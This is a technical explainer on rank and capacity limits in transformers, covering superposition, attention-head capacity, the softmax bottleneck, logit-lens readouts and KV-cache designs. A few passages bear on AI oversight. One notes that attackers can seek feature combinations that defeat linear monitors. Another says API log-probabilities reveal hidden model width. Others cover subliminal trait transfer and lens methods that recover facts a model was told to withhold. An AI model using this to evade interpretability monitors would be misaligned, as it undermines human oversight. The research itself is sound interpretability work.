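Training may also concentrate the overlap in part of a head. Any QK matrix is a sum of at most d_head channels, each pairing one direction on the query side with one on the key side (the matrix's singular vectors). *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) tested toy heads of dimension 5 on tasks with 5 to 10 relevant pairs of features. When there were more pairs than channels, the extra pairs mostly shared the weakest channel, and most of the other channels still corresponded to a single feature.

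### Dimensions, readable features and bits

The number of dimensions in a layer, the number of features that linear readers can recover from it, and the amount of information it holds are different quantities. A rank limit directly restricts only exact, independent readings. Suppose a layer with d dimensions stores n features, where feature j has direction a_j and its detector has weights b_j. For every detector to respond to its own feature and no other, the matrix of all products b_i · a_j must be the n-by-n identity. The vectors have d dimensions, so this matrix has rank at most d, while the identity has rank n. The detectors therefore cannot exactly read more than d independent features.

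Small errors change the count completely. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, asked how many dimensions are needed if at most k of n features are active and every linear reading must be accurate to within ε. Leaving out constants that depend on ε, they proved:

| Type of reader | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Linear, sufficient | k² log n |
| Linear, necessary | (k² / log k) · log(n/k) |
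| Non-linear, sufficient | k log(n/k) |

The last row is a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. In all three rows, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions for a fixed k, but linear readers need roughly k² dimensions, while non-linear ones need only k.

Garg and colleagues prove that k² log n dimensions suffice by choosing random directions. With enough dimensions, every pair overlaps by less than ε/k, so k active features cannot add more than ε to any reading. For the lower bound, they show that with too few dimensions, any large group of features contains a pair that interferes. Some detector therefore responds noticeably to at least 2k other features. At least k of those push its reading the same way, so activating them together pushes the error over the limit.

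These are worst-case guarantees. For a million features, 16 active at once and an allowed error of 0.5, the random construction needs about 57,000 dimensions, although the typical noise in 4,096 dimensions is only 0.06. The worst case matters for monitoring because an attacker can search for combinations of features that produce unusually large noise, even if ordinary text rarely contains them. The same lower bound holds for yes-or-no features, and adding a bias and an activation function to each detector does not significantly raise the number of features.

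Overlap between two feature directions does not by itself cause errors. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with the features "cat" and "happy". Suppose their directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine of 0.6. The detector (1, −0.75) has a dot product of 1 with the "cat" direction and 0 with the "happy" direction, and (0, 1.25) does the reverse. To avoid errors, each detector must be nearly at right angles to the other features' directions.

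Storage capacity is a much looser limit than linear readout. Identifying which 16 of a million features are active takes about 275 bits, while a head output of 128 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 2,048 bits. The output can therefore contain enough information to identify the active features even when no set of linear probes could read them all reliably.

### Storing relations in attention scores

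Superposition also affects where heads attend. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, asks how many relations between tokens the query and key weights of one layer can store. There are m items and m' directed relations, such as the link from a country to its capital. Given any selection of the items, the layer must find every related pair among them. The limited resource is the total key dimension, D_K = h · d_head, where h is the number of heads. In the main version of the model, the layer reports a relation if any head's score for it exceeds a fixed threshold. This version has no softmax, and its heads do not copy content.

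A counting argument gives the lower bound. The query and key matrices have 2 · d_model · D_K weights. If each weight holds b bits, the layer can distinguish at most 2^(2b · d_model · D_K) sets of relations, ignoring the threshold. It must have a different setting for every possible choice of m' relations from the m(m−1) ordered pairs, so

```
D_K ≥ (1 / (2b · d_model)) · log₂ C(m(m−1), m')
```

where C(N, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from N. For a fixed b, this is of order (m'/d_model) · log(m²/m'). Adler also proves the bound without fixing the number of bits. That version assumes that the weights and embeddings have bounded size and that a constant gap separates the scores of related and unrelated pairs. Both versions also cover softmax attention.

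As an example, take the 128,256 vocabulary tokens of Llama-3.1-8B and give each one an arbitrary target. With m' = m, the formula gives (128,256 / 4,096) × log₂(128,256) ≈ 31.3 × 17.0 ≈ 530 dimensions if the unknown constant is 1. With ten targets per token, it gives about 4,270, slightly more than the 32 × 128 = 4,096 dimensions of a full layer. (Llama's heads share key weights in groups of four, so its real budget is smaller.)

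Once the constant is included, the counting argument does not rule out a single head storing one arbitrary target per token. The list of targets takes about 2.4 million bits, and a head has about 1.05 million query and key weights, so it would need to store at least 2.25 bits per weight.

### Why more heads can reduce interference

Adler constructs weights that nearly achieve the lower bound. The first case is a model with a separate dimension for every item and one target per item. Each item gets a random signature, a list of d_head entries that are each +1 or −1. An item's key is its own signature, and its query is its target's signature. A correct pair then scores exactly d_head, while a wrong pair's score is around √d_head in size and can be positive or negative. A single head whose width is proportional to log m can separate all the correct pairs from the wrong ones.

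With fewer dimensions than items, the embeddings overlap. The head can only approximately recover which item it is looking at, so the signatures of other items leak into its queries and keys. If one head handles B items, the main noise term is about

```
noise ≈ (B / d_model) · √(d_head · log m)
```

The noise must stay below a fixed fraction of the signal, d_head, so a head with B items needs a width of at least order (B/d_model)² · log m. Doubling the number of items per head quadruples the required width. One head for all m items needs a width of order (m/d_model)² · log m, but m/d_model heads with d_model items each need only order (m/d_model) · log m dimensions in total. If m is eight times d_model, the single head needs about eight times as many dimensions as the smaller heads combined.

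Here every item has one target, so the advantage of multiple heads comes entirely from less noise per head. The usual explanation, that a token may need to attend to several places at once, does not apply. The advantage also depends on a non-linear step between the heads. If the layer just added all the scores, the heads would be equivalent to one wide head and the noise would return. Adler proves the advantage only for this type of construction, so a different design for a single head might do better.

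### The experiments

Adler tested these predictions by training the query and key weights on random one-target tasks with 64 to 512 items. The embeddings were fixed random vectors of 16, 32 or 64 dimensions. Each context contained 16 items. A configuration passed if its average F1 score over ten runs was at least 0.99 (1 is perfect).

Performance jumped from poor to nearly perfect within a narrow range of D_K. The smallest D_K that passed closely followed the predicted formula, at about 1.19 · m log m / d_model (R² = 0.944). The number of heads at that threshold rose roughly in line with m/d_model (R² = 0.824), and the heads were narrow, with 5 to 24 dimensions each. A single head often failed at every width tested, for example with 256 items in 32 dimensions. Making a single head wider than the model doesn't help, because its QK matrix can already have full rank when the two widths are equal.

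In further tests with 128 items and up to 16 targets each, the required budget grew with the number of relations, not the number of items. Softmax moved the threshold to larger budgets, but several heads still beat one whenever the embeddings were strongly compressed. Several heads also beat one when the layer had to retrieve a vector attached to the target. With 64 items in 16 dimensions, a single head failed, while layers with four or more heads succeeded, but in 32 dimensions a single head was competitive.

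The most realistic test used a complete transformer block and the fixed token embeddings of GPT-2, which have 768 dimensions. Adler assigned each of 6,144 common tokens a fixed partner. Each prompt contained 16 slots, each the sum of two token embeddings, followed by a query token. The model had to find the slot containing the query's partner and output the other token in it. All the necessary information was in one slot, so attending to several places could not help.

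With two or more heads, accuracy rose smoothly with D_K, and the best configurations were close to perfect at 512. Single-head models improved between 64 and 128 dimensions, but from 256 onwards many runs collapsed to near-zero accuracy and the rest stalled at around 81%. Splitting a small D_K across too many heads also reduced accuracy, as with eight heads of dimension 8. The collapses suggest that part of the advantage of multiple heads comes from easier training, since a wider head can represent everything a narrower one can.

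### From one layer to trained language models

Adler's bound covers only the query and key weights of one layer, but a real model can build up a relation over several layers. The bound also requires the layer to be able to store any possible set of m' relations, including random ones, whereas relations in language have structure. If 1,000 verbs must each attend to the same 1,000 nouns, there are a million relations, but one dimension is enough because the query can encode whether a token is one of the verbs and the key whether it is one of the nouns. For a million arbitrary relations in Llama-3.1-8B, the formula gives about 3,400 dimensions. The number of token pairs that a head links is therefore a poor guide to how much of its capacity it uses.

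Replacing softmax with a maximum over heads also makes the task easier, because the weaker heads add no noise to the strongest score. For softmax with one target per item, Adler's construction needs a budget of order (m/d_model) · (log m)², which is one logarithmic factor above the lower bound. Each head's width must also grow with the square of the logarithm of the context length, so that the correct token outweighs all the others.

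Experiments on language models do not support a general preference for many narrow heads. Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, trained models from scratch with the same total attention budget but different head dimensions in the layers that attend to the whole text. They tested them on 13 tasks, mostly retrieval, with texts of 4,096 to 262,144 tokens. Average scores out of 100 were:

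| Head dimension | 0.6 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters | 3 billion, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 31.3 | 35.9 | 48.3 |
| 256 | 35.5 | 36.7 | 51.8 |
| 512 | 41.2 | 50.9 | 58.5 |

Fewer, wider heads were better throughout, though next-token prediction loss during pretraining barely changed. The small-model scores are averages of three runs, with standard deviations of 4 to 8 points, and each large model had only one run. In the small models, widening only the queries and keys helped more than widening only the values, which suggests that the main difficulty was choosing the right position.

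The two sets of results are compatible if the best head width depends on the task. Adler's heads stored fixed relations and chose among 16 items. Going from 16 to 262,144 tokens raises the square of the logarithm about twentyfold, so the best heads should be much wider. But Tokui and colleagues also found that wider heads gained more from long-text training when the attention matrices were frozen. The benefit of wider heads therefore depends partly on how the rest of the network adapts, which the capacity bound does not cover.

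### Several tasks for one head

Some limits apply to a head's output even if its queries and keys are unrestricted. In *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation*, Hsu and Xu (2026) consider a head that reads a list of whole numbers and produces one vector. One linear classifier must recover the smallest number from that vector, and another must recover the largest. Two heads can do this with few dimensions and low precision, but a single head needs exponentially more dimensions or precision.

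For numbers from 1 to 100 million in a list of 20,001, two heads with 148-dimensional values are enough. With one head, the dimension multiplied by roughly the number of bits per entry must be at least 10,000. A head averages value vectors, so if it gives more weight to larger numbers, the smallest one contributes little and its value vector has to stand out from all the others. Giving more weight to smaller numbers creates the same problem for the largest. Any other ordering of the weights still contains a long rising or falling sequence, so finding either the smallest or the largest number remains hard.

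For some properties, no amount of width is enough. Suppose a head reads two bits, without information about their order, and a linear classifier must decide whether they differ. The inputs 00 and 11 produce two output vectors. For 01 and 10, the head outputs a weighted average of those two, which lies on the line between them. No linear classifier can put both ends of a line on one side and a point between them on the other. Two heads solve the problem, with one detecting whether either bit is 1 and the other whether both are. Hsu and Xu prove that for n bits, deciding whether the number of ones is odd requires

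```
(number of heads) × (degree of the polynomial classifier) ≥ n
```

A linear classifier has degree 1, so it needs at least 12 heads for 12 bits. A linear probe on one head can therefore miss a property that a probe on several heads would detect, even when the head's output has plenty of dimensions. However, real heads receive information about word order, and earlier layers may already have computed the property.

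### Interference in a trained model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) of Anthropic looked for interference in a one-layer transformer trained on ordinary text and code. The model has a width of 256, four heads of dimension 64 and 2.9 million parameters. They multiplied out its matrices to get the direct effect of each token, position or learned feature on every other unit and on the output. This produced about 331 million "virtual weights", all of which have to pass through the narrow residual stream. The researchers define interference weights as those that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

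For example, the model completes "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". Yet the largest direct weight from "IN" promotes "utions", a continuation that never occurs in the training data. Other parts of the model outweigh this effect, but anyone reading the weights alone would conclude that the model had learned to follow "IN" with "utions".

Turner and colleagues measured how much each weight changes the model's predictions and whether removing it raises or lowers the loss. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on predictions increased the loss by only about 0.01 nats, compared with a final training loss of about 3.33. Removing 85% increased it by less than 0.1 nats. Within each type of weight, the most influential weights were helpful and had at least ten times the effect of any harmful weight. Among weights with intermediate influence, helpful and harmful ones were mixed.

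In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, although many of those effects were too small to be statistically certain. Removing interference still left tens of millions of weights to explain, even in a model with a single layer. The size of a connection is therefore weak evidence of what it does, and a monitor built by inspecting weights needs testing on the model's behaviour.

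## Rank limits at the output layer

The output layer's rank limit, called the softmax bottleneck, restricts which predictions a model can make and may also slow its training. The limit matters for monitoring because researchers often interpret a head or neuron by passing its output through the same layer.

### The softmax bottleneck

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, derived the limit by treating a language as a large table. Each of the N rows is a context (the text so far), each of the V columns is a token, and each entry is the logarithm of the true probability that the token comes next. Call this table A. A model of width d tries to match A using a hidden state h_c (the final residual stream) for each context and an output vector w_t for each token, which is that token's row in the output matrix W:

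```
logit              ℓ(t, c) = h_c · w_t
log-probability    log p(t | c) = h_c · w_t − z_c,   z_c = log Σ_s exp(h_c · w_s)
```

If the rows of a matrix H are the hidden states, the table of logits is H Wᵀ, which has rank at most d. Taking the log of the softmax subtracts z_c from every entry in row c. As Kanai, Yamanaka and colleagues (2018) point out in *Sigsoftmax*, this adds only one new direction, the vector of all ones, so the table of log-probabilities has rank at most d + 1.

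If A has rank above d + 1, the model's prediction is therefore wrong in at least one context, no matter what its weights are or how powerful its earlier layers are. If A has rank d or less and the earlier layers can produce any hidden state, some choice of weights matches A exactly.

The theorem does not give the size of the errors, and nobody knows the rank of A for a natural language. Yang and colleagues could not prove that the rank is high, but they gave reasons to expect it. Predictions depend on context in many subtle ways. For example, "korea" often follows "north" in an article on international politics but rarely in a textbook on US domestic history. If A had low rank, a few hundred basic patterns would generate all such predictions, and linguists know of no such set. Models at the time had widths of a few hundred, while the rank of A could be as high as the vocabulary size, around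 100,000.

### A distribution the layer cannot produce

Take a model of width 2 with four tokens whose output vectors form a square:

| Token | Output vector | True probability | Best the layer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (1, 1) | 45% | 25% |
| queen | (−1, 1) | 5% | 25% |
| man | (1, −1) | 5% | 25% |
| woman | (−1, −1) | 45% | 25% |

The vectors for "king" and "woman" add up to zero, and so do those for "queen" and "man". The two pairs of logits therefore have the same sum, so P(king) × P(woman) = P(queen) × P(man) in every context. In the true distribution, these products are 0.2025 and 0.0025, so the layer can't match it. The usual training loss is lowest when the layer gives each token 25%.

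*Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (2023) uses the parallelogram formed by these four words as a simple example of the problem. *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions* (Chang and McCallum, 2022) describes the general case, where one hidden state cannot be close to the vectors of all the plausible next words if other words' vectors lie between them.

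Similar rules hold at any width. In Llama-3.1-8B, the log-probabilities in every prediction satisfy at least 128,256 − 4,096 − 1 = 124,159 independent linear equations. The LessWrong post *inferring the model dimension of api protected llms* explains how Finlayson and colleagues used the softmax bottleneck to work out the width of models whose developers keep it secret. Someone who collects the full log-probabilities for enough prompts can find the width by counting how many of the resulting vectors are linearly independent.

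### Evidence from small models

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) argued in *Why do small language models underperform?* that the bottleneck harms small models in practice. They studied Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints from throughout training. In models with up to 410 million parameters, the loss on the training corpus began to rise late in training. The final checkpoints were on average 8% worse than predicted by a scaling law fitted to larger models. On Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the 160-million-parameter model's perplexity rose from 24.6 at its best checkpoint to 32.9 at the end. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.) At about the same time, a few directions suddenly began to dominate the small models' output matrices. The timing suggests a link but does not show that the narrow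 output layer caused the decline.

Their second experiment tested the output layer directly. They froze several pretrained models and trained new output layers of limited rank on about 150 million tokens. Performance became noticeably worse once the rank fell below about 1,000, regardless of model size. Llama-3.1-8B has a width of 4,096, well above this threshold. However, the frozen layers had learned to work with a full-rank output layer and could not adapt to a low-rank one, so the threshold may differ for models trained with a low-rank output layer from the start.

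Godey and colleagues also estimated the rank of language by counting which tokens follow each four-token sequence. A rank of 1,000 to 2,000 was enough to halve the error in approximating the resulting probability table, but the error became negligible only at a rank of 10,000 to 15,000, which supports the view that text statistics have high rank. However, the loss of a one-billion-parameter model hardly changed until the approximation error was above 0.6 (on a scale where 1 means capturing nothing), so much of the missing rank seems to have little effect on prediction.

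The outputs of trained models also have a simpler structure than the vocabulary size suggests. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built matrices from models' logits across many prompts and responses, and found that low-rank matrices approximate them well. They could also generate a response to one prompt from a linear combination of the model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts. This result does not follow from the output layer's rank limit, because a response can be many tokens long. The finding is about models, and the language they imitate could still have a higher rank.

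### Getting the most likely tokens right

The theorem concerns whole distributions, while generating text depends mainly on the most likely tokens. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that a width of 2 is enough to give the most likely token its correct probability to any precision, whatever the vocabulary size V, though the other probabilities may still be wrong. If the output vectors are placed on a circle, as with the keys of an attention head, a hidden state that points at a token ranks it first, and lengthening the hidden state raises that token's probability from 1/V towards 1.

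*The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) extends this to the m most likely tokens. It proves that even a random output matrix can produce accurate probabilities for these tokens for fairly large m, and tests on random and trained matrices support this. Basri and Jacobs doubt that the bottleneck significantly limits large language models, though they also derive an upper bound on how many probabilities any output matrix can specify.

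These proofs show that suitable output vectors exist, but a trained model may have unsuitable ones. As with attention keys, a token can never rank first if its vector lies inside the smallest convex shape that contains the others (assuming the layer has no bias term). For example, if its vector is the average of three others, its logit is always the average of theirs. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, call such tokens unargmaxable, and a model that always picks the most likely token can never produce them. The paper also shows how the bottleneck restricts rankings in general. With four tokens in two dimensions and no bias, only 12 of the 24 possible orderings can occur, and the weights determine which 12.

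Grivas and colleagues searched 150 public models for unargmaxable tokens. For each token, their program started from a hidden state equal to the token's output vector. If another token scored higher, the program reflected the hidden state across the boundary between the two tokens and tried again, up to 2,500 times. They settled the remaining cases with linear programming, which is exact but slower.

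None of the seven language models, which included BERT and GPT-2, had any unargmaxable tokens. Of the 143 translation models, 13 did, all from one group of 32 models with a width of 512. The affected tokens were rare and mostly single characters or garbled fragments. Their rarity is not surprising, since a random output layer with 10,000 tokens should have no unargmaxable tokens above about 30 dimensions. However, Grivas and colleagues raise the possibility that the hidden states that rank some tokens first may be hard to find during training, even when they exist.

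### Training through a narrow layer

Godey and Artzi argue that the main harm occurs during training. The training signal starts at the logits. For each token, the gradient is the predicted probability, minus 1 if that token actually came next. Before it can reach any earlier layer, it has to pass back through W:

```
gradient at the logits          g = p − y     V numbers (y is 1 for the observed token, 0 elsewhere)
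gradient at the hidden state    Wᵀ g          d numbers
```

Backpropagation through W removes any part of g that is orthogonal to all d columns of W. Godey and Artzi prove that, under mild conditions, the gradients from many contexts span almost all V dimensions. To first order, a training step can change the table of logits only by a matrix of rank at most 2d (up to d from changes to the hidden states and up to d from changes to W), so it cannot follow the gradient exactly.

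In models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families, Godey and Artzi found that the part of the gradient that the output layer discards has 95–99% of the full gradient's norm (its length). The surviving part is at right angles to the discarded part, so by Pythagoras' theorem it has between √(1 − 0.99²) = 14% and √(1 − 0.95²) = 31% of the full length, not 1–5%. These values agree with the cosine similarities between the full and surviving gradients, which mostly lie between 0.1 and 0.3. A random subspace with 4,096 of 128,256 dimensions would keep about 18% of the length, so the output layer preserves roughly as much as chance would. Godey and Artzi also found that a relatively small number of well-chosen directions could capture 50–70% of the signal.

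The discarded share alone does not show that training suffers, because the hidden state still receives its exact gradient. The discarded part corresponds to logit changes that no hidden state could produce with the current W. Two training experiments give better evidence.

Godey and Artzi trained eight models with about two billion parameters on 11 billion tokens. All had the same six-layer transformer of width 4,096, but the rank of the output layer varied from 32 to 4,096. Higher ranks gave lower loss throughout. The model with rank 4,096 matched the final loss of the model with rank 32 after 700 million tokens, about one-sixteenth of the training data. Doubling the rank from 2,048 to 4,096 still raised the average benchmark score by 0.55 points. The threshold in the frozen models was about 1,000, so gains at these higher ranks fit the idea that a narrow layer slows the training of the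 layers before it. But a lower rank also restricts the distributions a model can express, and this experiment cannot separate the two effects.

The other experiment used an artificial language, SpamLang, in which every sequence repeats a single randomly chosen token. A model of width 576 can express the right predictions for any vocabulary size. Godey and Artzi trained such models on 41 million tokens with vocabularies from 1,024 to 131,072. Learning became harder as the vocabulary grew, and with the largest vocabularies no learning rate they tried worked properly. A sample from the model trained with a vocabulary of 16,384 repeated its starting token, but a sample from the one trained with 131,072 soon produced other tokens.

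This shows that training can fail on a task that the output layer is able to express. It is weaker evidence that the lost gradient is the cause, because the amount of training data stayed the same as the vocabulary grew, so the average token appeared about 40,000 times with the smallest vocabulary but only about 300 times with the largest. Godey and Artzi also tried three direct ways to preserve more of the gradient: pushing the output matrix towards orthogonality, adding a loss term to align the updates with the full gradient, and sending errors back through random weights. All three slowed learning.

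### Proposed remedies

Yang and colleagues proposed a mixture of softmaxes, in which the model averages several distributions computed from different hidden states. Two distributions are enough for the four words above. One gives "king" about 90% and "queen" and "man" 5% each, while the other does the same with "woman" in place of "king". Their average is exactly the true distribution. On Penn Treebank, a small language-modelling benchmark, a mixture reduced perplexity from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters.

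The main drawback of using a mixture of K distributions is that the output step takes K times as much computation (*The Quantum Shortcut*, 2026). Mixtape replaced the mixture with a gating method that needs less computation. Kanai and colleagues multiplied the exponential in the softmax by a sigmoid function, which raises the possible rank without extra parameters. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities* (2019) let the model learn the non-linear function instead.

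None of these became standard, and the usual design is still one linear layer followed by a softmax. They also would not remove the gradient bottleneck. Godey and Artzi point out that the gradient has to return through the same d numbers used to compute the logits, whatever function computes them.

*MultiHashFormer* (Xue, Yamaguchi and Aletras, 2026) removes the single output matrix for a different reason, to stop it growing with the vocabulary. It gives each token a short code of three or four numbers, which the model predicts one after another. At about one billion parameters, one version scored 35.8% on Lambada, compared with 30.4% for a standard transformer with the same parameter count, but scored lower on a set of science questions, 68.3% compared with 69.9%. All the predictions still start from one hidden state, so the limit on the gradient remains.

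### Reading components through the output layer

The output matrix is also a common tool for interpretation. The logit lens applies it to the residual stream after an earlier layer, which shows what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. Direct logit attribution applies it to the output u of a single head or neuron:

```
logit lens                  W · norm(x)       x = residual stream after an earlier layer
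direct logit attribution    (w_t · u) / s     s = scale factor of the final normalisation
```

The result is a list of tokens that the component promotes or suppresses, which is easier to interpret than a vector of 4,096 numbers.

*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) notes that the logit lens often fails at middle layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that it gave no plausible predictions in models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. One reason is that layers may represent the same feature in different directions. The tuned lens corrects for this by learning a linear map, plus a constant, from each layer to the last, and applying it before the output matrix.

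*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measures how much the logit lens misses at a given layer. It trains a small neural network to correct the hidden state, then subtracts the logit lens's accuracy before correction from its accuracy after. A large gap shows that the layer contains the information in a form the output matrix cannot use. The paper takes this as a sign of non-linear encoding, but the gap does not distinguish that from a simple change of direction, which a small network can also correct.

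### Writing towards one token raises others

If a component writes along the output vector w_t of token t, the logit of every other token i changes in proportion to w_i · w_t. Llama-3.1-8B has about 31 tokens per dimension, so its output vectors cannot all be at right angles, and some of these changes are unavoidable.

*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured the effect. Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait between models through training data that does not openly express it. The trait was a preference for a particular token, such as "owl" or "seven", and the experimenters removed that token from the training targets. The preference still transferred, through changes in the probabilities of other tokens. For "seven", the tokens that rose most were "eight", "nine" and "six", and for "owl" they included "eagle". Across all other tokens,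 the rank correlation between a token's increase in logit and the similarity of its output vector to the preferred token's was 0.44. A shift of the hidden state in a single direction explained 99.5% of the variation in these increases.

The paper attributes the overlap between words such as "seven" and "eight" to the softmax bottleneck, but the rank limit alone probably explains little of it. Random vectors in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.016. Similar words overlap much more because training gives them similar vectors, which would also happen in a wider model.

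Direct logit attribution cannot tell whether a component is promoting "seven" or "eight" when the two tokens' output vectors nearly coincide. The overlap also doesn't show that the model uses one token to produce the other. A "link" between tokens can mean at least four different things, according to *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026), which separately measures the model's behaviour, the geometry of the output vectors, what the output layer can read from a hidden state, and what happens when a hidden state from one prompt replaces that of another.

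### Directions the output layer barely reads

An output matrix with far more rows than columns normally has no exact null space, so different hidden states produce different logits, but some directions in the residual stream affect the logits much more than others. A singular value decomposition ranks these directions by singular value, which measures how much the logits change when the stream moves one unit along a direction. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that in GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, the singular values fall sharply to nearly zero at around the 755th direction, so movement along about a dozen directions barely changes the logits.

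Some neurons in the last feedforward block write almost entirely to these directions. They affect the output through the final normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Suppose three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, which give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a neuron doubles the length of the residual stream by writing in an ignored direction, the normalisation halves everything else. The logits become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The ranking stays the same, but the model is less confident. Researchers call these neurons entropy neurons, because entropy measures how spread out a distribution is.

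Stolfo and colleagues confirmed the mechanism by ablation. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average, once letting the normalisation scale change and once holding it fixed. For 100 random neurons, both versions changed the loss by about the same amount. For six entropy neurons, holding the scale fixed removed much of the effect on the loss, and in some cases nearly all of it. Direct logit attribution also treats the scale as fixed, so it captures little of what these neurons do. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in several other models, including LLaMA2 7B.

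In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) studied a larger group of weakly read directions. He defined the dark subspace as the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values, which is 256 of 5,120 dimensions in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA2. Removing signals in this subspace after an early layer sharply increased the loss on a sample of 405 texts, so the subspace is important to the model even though it barely affects the logits directly.

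The dark subspace mainly supports attention sinks. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to copy must still attend somewhere, usually to the marker at the start of the text. In this model, an early feedforward block writes a large vector at that position, almost entirely in the dark subspace, which attracts the surplus attention. When Cancedda swapped dark signals between texts, the darkest 5% no longer had a special effect. Swapping leaves the starting marker unchanged because it is the same in every text. Filtering only the starting marker brought the effect back. With the dark subspace intact, removing a quarter of all directions after layer 12 raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74.

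Attention sinks may not be the only use of these directions. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) uses the dark subspace at later positions in the text to measure how much a model relies on its context. A linear probe trained on the full residual stream can use these directions like any others, because its weights do not depend on the output matrix. Even readouts that pass through the output matrix can reveal more than the final prediction does. According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), earlier work with the logit lens and the tuned lens recovered facts that the model was explicitly told not to reveal.

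## What a single head can read and write

A head copies nothing from the null space of its OV matrix. In Llama-3.1-8B, this null space covers at least 3,968 of the 4,096 dimensions at an attended position. Content in the null space can still affect the head's output indirectly, because the keys come from a separate matrix with a different null space. Content that W_V ignores may therefore raise a position's attention score and change how much of that position's other content the head copies.

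### How much of a direction gets through

The rows of W_V span the head's value space, which has 128 dimensions. Any direction in the residual stream has a part inside this space and a part at right angles to it, and the head receives only the part inside. A random direction spreads its squared length evenly, on average, over all 4,096 dimensions. The expected share that gets through is therefore

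```
one head      128 / 4,096   = 3.1% of the squared length   (18% of the length)
whole layer   1,024 / 4,096 = 25% of the squared length    (50% of the length)
```

The figure for the layer follows from the eight value matrices that its 32 heads share.

A head loses information because its value space crowds features together. The typical cosine between two random directions rises from 0.016 in the residual stream to 0.09 in the value space, so features that barely overlapped before interfere much more in the head's output. The projection also shrinks the signal, but shrinking alone loses nothing, since a later layer can scale the signal up again.

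Trained features are not random directions, because training shapes W_V and the features together. If later positions need a feature, training can turn a row of W_V towards it, or move the feature into directions that some head already reads. Such a feature can keep all of its length. A feature that matters only at its own position can sit in the null space at no cost. The 3% is thus an average over all directions, most of which may mean nothing to the model, and it does not predict how well a head reads any particular feature. For that, a researcher has to project the feature's direction u onto the value space:

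```
share read = |P u|² / |u|²,   P = W_Vᵀ (W_V W_Vᵀ)⁻¹ W_V
```

The limit applies to each layer separately, and different layers can read different sets of 1,024 dimensions. Over 32 layers, the model could therefore copy everything at a position, provided the content stays in the residual stream until a layer reads it.

### Shared and compressed values

While generating text, a model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. This KV cache takes up a lot of memory in long texts, so designers have changed the attention layer to shrink it. In the original multi-head design, every head has its own keys and values. In multi-query attention, all heads share one set. In grouped-query attention, which Llama-3.1-8B uses, each group of heads shares a set. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) presents the three as a continuum. *Tucker Attention*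 (2026) points out that sharing also limits the rank of a layer's combined key weights, and of its combined value weights, to the number of sets times the head dimension.

Multi-head latent attention compresses instead of sharing. The layer first reduces each position's vector to a short latent vector c, and every head computes its own keys and values from it:

```
c_j = W_down x_j        k_j = W_UK c_j        v_j = W_UV c_j
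```

The model caches c_j and a small extra key that encodes position. The heads' values can all differ, but none of them can contain anything that W_down discarded. For a layer with the width and heads of Llama-3.1-8B, the designs compare as follows:

| Design | Numbers cached per token and layer | Dimensions the layer can copy from |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-head, 32 sets | 8,192 | 4,096 |
| Grouped-query, 8 sets | 2,048 | 1,024 |
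| Latent, width 512 | 512, plus the position key | 512 |
| Multi-query, 1 set | 256 | 128 |

Most current open-weight models stay well below the full width. The sizes below come from the Institute of Foundation Models' technical report *K2-Horizon* (2026), DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), and *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026).

| Model | Width | Heads per layer | Head dimension | Dimensions a layer can copy from | Share of width |
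|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 32 | 128 | 1,024 | 25% |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 6,144 | 48 | 128 | 1,024 | 17% |
| Kimi-Linear 48B | 2,304 | 32 | 128 | 512 | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5,120 | 64 | 512 | 512 | 10% |

The DeepSeek model has wide heads but unusually narrow layers. It follows a design from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) in which one entry of 512 numbers serves as both key and value for every head. Each of the 64 heads can read up to 512 dimensions, but they all read the same ones. The last 20 layers also share a single set of entries, and 18 earlier layers share three sets, in which each entry merges two tokens. Every layer has separate entries for the latest 128 tokens. For older tokens, the whole model stores 3 × 256 + 512 = 1,280 numbers per token, compared with 65,536 in Llama-3.1-8B.

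In many recent models, these limits apply to only a minority of layers. In Kimi K3, 24 of the 93 layers use latent attention, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). The other 69 use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of separate entries for each token.

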